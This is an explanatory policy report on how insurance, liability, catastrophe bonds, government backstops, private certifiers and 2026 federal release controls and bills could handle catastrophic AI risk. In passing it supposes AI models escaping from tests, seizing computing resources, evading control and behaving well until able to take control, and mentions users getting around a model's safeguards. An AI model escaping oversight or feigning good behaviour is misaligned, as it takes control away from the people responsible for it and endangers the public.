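Insurers also have little idea how large the losses could be. Known AI losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and none was a catastrophe. Loss data also goes out of date quickly as AI improves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months.

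An insurer without useful data can still analyze how a disaster might happen. Trout reviewed the record on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and found that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognized it, even if they are very unsure how likely it is. They do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. Life insurers coped with COVID-19, for example, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Insurers can at least already imagine a week without payment networks.

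Observing how careful developers are may be the easiest condition to meet, because an insurer with only six very large customers can afford to keep engineers at each of them. But outsiders currently struggle to judge the most advanced models. In a June 2026 analysis cited by CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re attributed this to restricted access and tests that have become too easy, and concluded that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

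The last condition is that insurers have enough capital. By Trout's figures, US property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion more than they owe, and this money also has to support all their other policies. A $400 billion disaster would use up more than a third of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

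### One fault, thousands of claims

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing that amount because its AI system fails. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $1 billion. The number of claims would rarely be far from 100, so $1.3 billion would be enough in about 998 years out of 1,000.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the only risk is a 1% yearly chance of a fault that makes it fail everywhere at once. Claims still average $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. It has to keep enough capital to cover that year. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, the premium rises from about $102,000 per business to more than $800,000. Signing up more customers no longer reduces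 the capital needed per policy, because each new policy adds $10 million to the claims in the bad year.

Real AI risks lie between these extremes. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A bad update to one of those models could affect every application built on it. A court ruling that widened liability for AI could also lead to claims against thousands of unrelated businesses. But most application developers keep a second company's model in reserve, and developers fix known faults quickly. A backup model helps most in an outage, when the failure is obvious, and much less when the first model has been giving wrong answers for weeks without anyone noticing.

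Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports an Aon executive's view that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error. How much an insurer pays for such a loss can depend on the policy's wording, because many policies limit the payment for each event. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Courts would face a similar question if one flawed dataset led a model to make thousands of similar mistakes.

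An insurer that covered the developer in the running example could also face claims from its other customers. If the disaster shut down payment networks, shops and banks might claim under their own policies in the same week, while the insurer's investments lost value.

### What insurers sold in late 2026

Businesses still get most of their AI cover from ordinary policies that don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that these policies account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers haven't charged for this exposure, and many are now preparing to remove the cover.

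Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

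CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by April. Not every insurer that files for an exclusion plans to use it. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and has said it doesn't currently plan to apply the exclusion. Other insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes one from Berkley that bars claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone.

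Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, are adding explicit cover for AI. But Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI loss, and that some insurers exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers. Customers may therefore be covered for ordinary AI failures but not for a catastrophe. Trout expects existing policies to exclude failures of critical infrastructure as well, so they would not cover the payment-network disaster.

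Brokers, who arrange insurance for businesses, have objected to the exclusions. In October 2026 the head of Marsh's brokerage business wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on an exclusion. Verisk was nevertheless considering another exclusion, for AI agents.

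Policies written specifically for AI are small. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers the same limit. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though people familiar with the matter disagreed about the amount. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

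George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could. He told the Journal that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Insurers could still influence developers through the policies they do sell. David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could help enforce the September 2026 accord. An insurer could in some cases refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally. That would give executives a reason to act on such reports, but also to discourage staff from writing them.

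### A narrow mandate and a developers' mutual

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do, according to CSIS. Trout supports a mandate for frontier developers but argues that a badly designed one would achieve very little.

In Trout's example of a badly designed mandate, many companies would have to buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of AI harms, and insurers could write their own exclusions. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, sell cheap policies for everything else, and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would buy from their captive insurers.

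Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few developers with the most advanced models, and only to catastrophes that the law specifies. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating. The policy couldn't exclude infrastructure failures, weapons of mass destruction or the effects of widespread AI agents. Developers would pay yearly premiums, and the insurer would pay when a developer was liable for one of the specified catastrophes.

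A developer couldn't meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer it owns, that covered only its parent. Alphabet and Microsoft already own captives, and a policy from one would mostly move money around inside the company. Allowing such policies would also leave smaller developers to find cover without the industry's richest members.

Conventional insurers probably wouldn't sell this much coverage. The insurers Trout spoke to might cover a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the policy limit, but Trout expects the market to fail well before coverage reaches $2 billion. At the same rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120–200 million a year, compared with a fair premium of $20 million if the yearly chance of a full payout were 1%.

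Trout would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly, probably at a higher price. The threat matters because a mutual needs money before it has collected many premiums. If six developers each bought $2 billion of coverage, their fair premiums would total $120 million a year. To pay a full claim in its first year, the mutual would need about $1.9 billion more, or over $300 million from each member.

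The mutual could reward careful members with lower premiums, but at this size the reward would be small. The safety measure in the running example would cost the developer $1 billion and save it $10 million a year in fair premiums. The mutual would have more influence through its power to inspect members and refuse them cover. It could also fund shared research, with help from engineers on loan from its members. If the research halved every member's risk, the mutual would save an average of $60 million a year in claims.

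AIUC could gain business from a mandate. It didn't fund the paper, though, and the insurer Trout favors most would belong to the developers.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly return. If a disaster specified in the bond happened, some or all of the money would go toward damages and the investors would lose it. Because the money is set aside in advance, payment would not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

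The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, so a developer would pay 10–14% of the sum insured each year. The rate would depend on an independent safety index, so a developer with better safeguards would pay less. Five developers each spending $10 million a year could support $350–500 million of cover in total. The proposal suggests that the market could reach $3–5 billion within years, and that regulators could make the bonds a condition of a license.

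High prices increase the reward for care. Suppose the law required the developer in the running example to issue a $20 billion bond, and investors charged the average loss plus five times that amount. The developer would pay $1.2 billion a year with a 1% risk. The safety measure would halve that, and the $600 million saving would be six times the saving under a fair premium. If a disaster would still cost the developer $20 billion beyond the bond, the measure would be worth $700 million a year to it, which is much closer to the measure's $1 billion cost than under any $20 billion insurance policy. This result depends on the developer receiving full credit for the measure in the index, and on a bond at least 40 times larger than the $500 million that all five developers might support at first.

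The proposal leaves open what should trigger payment:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| **A court awards damages** | The payment matches the developer's liability. | Victims may wait years. |
| **A measurable event, such as a model seizing computing resources** | Payment is fast. | The event may do no harm, or a disaster may happen without it. |
| **Industry-wide AI losses pass a set total** | Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible. | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones. |

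A bond could also combine two of these, with the event freezing the money and a court later deciding who receives it.

Investors may not want catastrophe bonds for AI. A hurricane rarely affects the whole stock market, but an AI disaster would probably cut the value of AI companies just as bondholders lost their money. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, and that if the bonds didn't sell, it would suggest the risk is higher than developers admit. Weak demand could equally mean that investors didn't understand the bonds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, and that someone still has to do the expensive work of assessing the risk.

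### A government insurer

Some AI disasters would be too large for insurers and bond investors to cover, even together. Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the government insure these itself and charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run.

A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do and survey experts, including the developers' own, on how likely they are. It would encourage honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so experts can usually earn the most by answering truthfully.

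A developer would still want to understate its own risk to reduce its fee. Trout suggests ignoring the developer's answers when setting that fee, and making sure that most of the experts are independent. The method works only if experts expect most of the others to be honest. It also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so experts who share the same mistake can all be paid for it.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that several developers support. Under the formula Trout adopts, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If six developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $36 million, of which the government would pay $30 million. If one developer gave $6 million alone, the government would add nothing. The matching money gives developers a reason to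 fund research that their rivals can copy.

A fair fee, like a premium for full insurance, would fall by $2 billion a year if the developer in the running example adopted the safety measure. The developer would adopt the measure even if most victims had no valid legal claim, because it would be paying for the expected harm in advance. However, Trout's sample survey question covers only the likelihood of a disaster for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended on that answer alone, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. The US government made this mistake with nuclear plants, whose fees for government cover depended on their maximum power output.

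Trout's short paper doesn't specify what would trigger payment to victims. As Trout acknowledges, the scheme can also be seen as a tax on risk, and it could make developers more careful even if the government never paid a claim.

### Dividing the loss into layers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines several of these ideas in a structure modeled on nuclear insurance. Private insurers would cover the first losses, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds would provide additional coverage, and the government would pay for losses beyond what the private sector could bear. Developers would pay for the private layers and might also contribute to the government layer. The proposal doesn't specify the size of each layer.

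Insurers in the private layers would encourage care through premiums, inspections and safety standards. The government could require better security or more disclosure in return for its promise. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities that no private inspector could run.

The report also discusses making one party exclusively liable to victims, as US nuclear law does in effect. Otherwise the developer, its cloud provider and its customers might all buy insurance against the same disaster, using up scarce capital several times over.

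AIUC led the report, whose co-authors include employees of the insurers Generali and QBE, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies could benefit from government help with the largest losses, although the report says its co-authors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

CSIS also recommends a federal backstop but warns against simply copying the nuclear one. A nuclear accident happens at one of about a hundred known reactors, so everyone can tell when the backstop applies. But a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and an official would have to decide which losses came from the same fault.

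It would be better to make these decisions before a disaster. After September 11, insurers suddenly withdrew terrorism cover. Builders and airlines could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which held up construction projects and grounded flights until the government intervened.

### Objections

Critics argue that nobody can price these risks. Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, but replies that regulators would have the same problem. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size would discourage risky releases, though it would do little to encourage safety measures. If a developer halved its risk, an insurer that had put the risk at 1% would take $100 million off the premium for a $20 billion policy, while one that had put it at 0.1% would take off only $10 million.

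The cover may also be too small to matter.

| Cover | Amount | Share of a $20 billion policy | Share of a $400 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Munich Re's AI policy** | $50 million | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| **OpenAI's reported cover in 2025** | Up to $300 million | 1.5% | 0.08% |
| **First catastrophe bonds, all developers together** | $350–500 million | 1.8–2.5% | 0.09–0.13% |
| **Minimum under Trout's mandate** | $2 billion | 10% | 0.5% |
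| **The most any company can buy** | $20 billion | 100% | 5% |

All of these sums would cover almost none of the victims' losses in the $400 billion disaster. The best argument for insurance despite this is that large and medium-sized disasters often have the same causes. An insurer that would lose $2 billion if a model escaped from a test has a reason to insist on secure tests, which would also help prevent a $400 billion disaster. But the insurer still has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond those it covers.

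Insurers may also offer developers lax terms to win their business. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security. They also reimbursed customers' ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. A single insurer for all frontier developers would remove this competitive pressure. But if the developers owned that insurer, they could agree to give themselves lax terms. Trout's requirement of a high credit rating is therefore important, because the rating agency would at least object if the mutual charged too little to pay its claims.

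A government backstop could make developers careless. If the developer were legally liable for the full $400 billion and able to pay it, the safety measure would be worth $2 billion a year to it. A free backstop covering everything above $20 billion would reduce that to $100 million a year. The US terrorism backstop doesn't charge insurers in advance, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that it has created moral hazard.

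Supporters reply that the government would have to help after a disaster anyway, so it should charge for its protection now. A fair fee for covering the remaining $380 billion would be $3.8 billion a year, or $1.9 billion with the safety measure. The measure would then save the developer $1.9 billion on the fee and $100 million on its private policy, which together equal the measure's full $2 billion value. This argument holds if the fee depends on each developer's precautions. If every developer paid the same fee, one that skipped the measure would lose only the $100 million saving on its private policy, and the public would bear nearly all of the extra risk.

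## When safety rules are needed as well

Insurance, disclosure and liability all leave the developer to decide which precautions to take, while a safety rule takes that decision away. In the running example, a regulator could order the developer to adopt the $1 billion measure, regardless of what a disaster would cost the developer. If the regulator was right about the measure, society would gain an average of $1 billion a year. If the measure cut the yearly risk only from 1% to 0.9%, it would be worth $400 million a year, and the rule would waste $600 million a year.

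### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety rules on four points. Liability has the advantage when firms know more about the risk than the government does, because it lets them choose the precautions. Rules have the advantage when firms couldn't pay for all the harm they might do, or when victims might never sue them. The fourth point is what each system costs to run.

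Liability can cost less to enforce than regulation. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that a court examines a firm's care only after somebody is harmed, while a regulator has to check every year. For a disaster with a 1% yearly chance, the court would do this about once a century. But even if an agency spent $100 million a year checking the developer, that would be only a twentieth of what the safety measure is worth. Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that 85% of the money in the federal vaccine injury scheme reaches victims, compared with about half in lawsuits.

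The table applies the tests to four AI failures.

| | Chatbot gives wrong advice | Coding agent halts a payment network | Model helps someone release a pathogen | Loss of control that nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who knows more?** | The developer and the user | The developer knows the model; the operator knows the network | The developer knows the model; the government knows more about weapons | Nobody knows much, but the developer has the best evidence |
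| **Can the developer pay?** | Yes | The richest probably can | No | No |
| **Can it escape a lawsuit?** | Often, because many losses are too small to sue over | Often, because of contract caps and the rule against purely financial claims | Probably, by blaming the criminal | Certainly |
| **Which is cheaper to run?** | Liability | Unclear | Rules | Rules |
| **Main tool** | Liability | Wider liability, insurance and some rules | Rules | Rules |

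No agency could check a chatbot's billions of answers in advance, so liability suits that case. Consumer agencies can help where each victim has lost too little to sue. For the payment network, a legislature could let shops claim lost sales, as Congress did for oil spills. It could also require the network's operator to keep a backup system, which financial regulators can check without understanding the AI model.

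The pathogen case fails the tests for liability much more clearly. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Weil 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*), about nine times Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading. If a developer with that market value had a 1% yearly chance of causing a pandemic that costly, halving the risk would be worth $80 billion a year to society and at most $8.75 billion to its shareholders.

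In the last case, only the knowledge test counts against rules, because a regulator would have to order precautions whose effect nobody has measured and might choose the wrong ones. But after such a disaster, no court, insurer or government would be left to compensate anyone. Trout notes that governments therefore lack their usual financial reason to reduce a risk, which is that they expect to pay for part of the damage.

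### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) thinks liability can do more than these tests suggest. Other scholars see it as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives, but Weil argues that it directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

Courts can't collect damages for a catastrophe that ruins the developer, so Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting them earlier. When a model causes a smaller harm that reveals a larger danger, the court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. In simplified form,

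punitive damages = *N* × (*h* / *C*)

where *N* is the average harm that the developer could never have paid for, *h* is the victim's loss, and *C* is the average harm that the developer could have paid for. Both averages are estimates of what a reasonable person would have expected before anything went wrong. Weil would also adjust the award according to how far precautions against the small harm reduce the large one.

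Suppose the developer in the running example is liable for the full $400 billion but worth only $100 billion. It can't pay the other $300 billion, so at a 1% yearly risk, *N* is $3 billion a year. Suppose it also has a 10% yearly chance that a model escapes from a test and does $50 million of damage, which makes *C* $5 million a year. After such an escape, the court would award $3 billion × ($50 million / $5 million), or $30 billion.

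If the safety measure halves the chance of both events, the developer's average yearly costs are as follows.

| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Punitive damages after a minor escape** | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| **Loss of the company in a disaster** | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **Total** | $4 billion | $2 billion |

The measure now saves the developer $2 billion a year, exactly what it is worth to society, so the developer adopts it. Without punitive damages it would have saved only $500 million.

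Weil's proposal has serious legal and practical problems. The award in the example is 600 times the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would satisfy the Constitution. Trout adds that courts would have to estimate the larger risk without a good method. A jury that put the yearly risk of disaster at 0.1% would award $3 billion, while one that put it at 10% would award $300 billion and bankrupt the developer. With awards this unpredictable, Trout argues, developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research. Trout would rather charge developers in advance for government insurance.

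Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose a cheap fix halves the chance of a minor escape but leaves the chance of disaster at 1%. If the award stayed at $30 billion, the developer would save $1.5 billion a year for almost nothing. Weil's formula would correct this by doubling the award to $60 billion, because *C* has halved and *N* hasn't changed. But a developer that eliminated minor escapes would never pay. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that developers might prevent only the small accidents, and says the adjustment for how closely the two risks are linked should therefore be given a lot of weight.

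Concealment may be a bigger problem. Anthropic found its 2026 intrusions by searching its own test records, and a developer that expected a $30 billion penalty would have a strong reason not to search. Punitive damages would need to be paired with a rule requiring developers to look for near misses and report them, with heavy penalties for hiding one.

Weil (2024) also concedes in *The limits of liability* that the proposal fails for dangers that give no warning. A model might behave well until it could successfully take control, so the near-miss approach may be weakest for disasters that leave no one alive to sue.

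### Who should do the checking

A government that orders precautions has to check that developers take them, and its staff may know much less about AI than the developers do. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set goals and license private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one.

Ball, a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license several private certifiers, each of which would publish safety standards and audit its clients once a year. In return for joining, a developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for its own accidents, such as a model escaping from a test.

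Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with electricity and telephones. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company that carried the call, and intelligence has even more uses than a telephone. But AI developers, unlike phone companies, can limit what their product teaches people about pathogens by training it to refuse. The protection also removes liability where developers already have too little to lose. Shavell's 1983 model supports keeping liability, since combining it with a required safety standard is often better in the model than using either alone.

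Weil's main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their securities to whichever agency would rate them highest, and Weil expects developers likewise to shop for lenient certifiers. A regulator would need expertise to punish leniency, but private certifiers were to be used because regulators lack that expertise.

Weil would give the job of approving developers to insurers, who lose money when they approve a dangerous one. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with money from fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the people a faulty product would hurt are usually its buyers.

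Advocates of certifiers can reasonably reply that, under Ball's proposal, when a certifier loses its license for negligence, all its clients lose their legal protection, even those that did nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient certifier has six clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of disaster, and would lose its license after any of those disasters. Each client then has a 5.9% yearly chance of losing its protection. If using a lenient certifier would save a developer the $1 billion cost of the safety measure, the developer would still choose a strict one if it valued the protection at more than about $17 billion. If each client could lose its protection only through its own disaster, that threshold would be $100 billion.

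The protection may be worth much less than $17 billion, because developers can often defeat claims about misuse without it. A government might also hesitate to revoke the license of a certifier that most of the industry used. A better remedy would be to assign certifiers at random and pay them from a common fund, which worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat. That would sacrifice some of the competition that Ball wants, but the problem arises because certifiers compete to please developers.

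Insurers don't solve the problem for the largest disasters either, since they lose only what their policies cover. Weil accepts that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect.

Some US states have begun to try certifiers. Weil reports that Connecticut will let a state agency approve up to five certifiers, whose certificates will help developers in court but not fully protect them. A California bill that offered stronger protection failed in 2026.

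### The government's control of releases in 2026

The federal government began to control model releases before Congress had passed any law on them. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president couldn't have created a licensing system without authority under an existing or new law.

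After reports that users could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the model and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. On June 12 Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned the next day, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports.

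OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organizations the government had vetted. The company said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

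These events show that a government can stop a release within hours, which no court or insurer could do, but they are a poor model for safety rules. A developer can't take precautions to meet a standard it hasn't seen, so an unpredictable ban encourages less care than a published rule with the same penalty. Secret standards also lead people to suspect the government's motives. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the withdrawal was partly an attempt to hurt the company. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to hold up a developer's revenue could demand concessions unrelated to safety.

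### The competing federal bills

Congress could replace this system with published rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on private certifiers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test models itself, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives its terms.

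| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The Energy Department |
| **Which developers** | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending in three years | Developers of frontier models | Those with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations |
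| **When the government can stop a model** | When catastrophic risk is imminent | When a judge agrees that there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Before release, if the developer hasn't complied with testing |

The source for the FRONTIER Act's thresholds is an opinion newsletter, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Somewhat smaller developers would need a yearly independent audit instead of a licensed verifier. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside audits aren't enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November.

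Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would have to go to court to do so. This seems intended to prevent another withdrawal like the one in June. The draft covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, so, like SB 53, it would not cover the payment-network accident. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override some state laws.

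The developer in the running example has a 1% chance of disaster every year. There may be no point before the disaster when anyone could call it "imminent", so a judge applying Anthropic's draft would probably have no grounds to act. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers have the same limit, but its verifiers would also judge whether a developer's precautions keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, and could object to a steady 1% risk. Fathom (2026) supports the bill and wants the government to be able to make developers fix such weaknesses earlier.

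### The case against mandates

Compliance costs burden small firms most. If certification cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of the revenue of a developer earning $50 billion and 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. Exempting small developers largely solves this problem, and the FRONTIER Act exempts those below a revenue threshold from its most expensive requirements. The newsletter also warns that qualified assessors may be scarce. If only three firms can do the work and each appointment takes nine months, a new developer could run out of money while waiting. The bill would have a federal watchdog study the supply of assessors every year, but the studies would not increase that supply by themselves.

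Established companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic wrote a bill that would regulate the company, and OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. A company's support doesn't make a rule bad, since a careful developer benefits when careless rivals have to spend as much as it does. But if insurance were compulsory and established developers owned the only insurer, they could keep out a new competitor by refusing to cover it. A law that created such an insurer should make it accept any developer that meets published standards, and let developers it refuses appeal to a regulator.

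Rules written around today's technology go out of date quickly. Ball warned in 2025 that a fixed computing threshold would gradually cover smaller firms as large training runs became ordinary. The opposite problem appeared first, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the same figure, and the Energy Department could change it only with Congress's approval. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, which would close this gap by covering a company's smaller models too. But a revenue threshold could miss a new company that builds a dangerous model before it has many customers.

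The remaining objection is that strict American rules would help foreign developers. RANE argues that limits on releases could slow US innovation and let Chinese competitors win customers abroad. Ball similarly argues that a single bad ruling in a lawsuit could delay the industry by months when "every month matters". The strength of this objection depends on what a mandate requires. The $1 billion safety measure would cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue 2% of that revenue, which is unlikely to decide who leads in AI. A rule that held back every new model for several months could help foreign rivals far more.

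Weil adds that developers could move to countries with weaker liability laws, where American victims would struggle to collect damages, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. The United States could also require insurance from every company that sells AI there, including foreign ones. This requirement wouldn't reach a foreign developer that published its model's weights for anyone to download and kept no assets in the United States.
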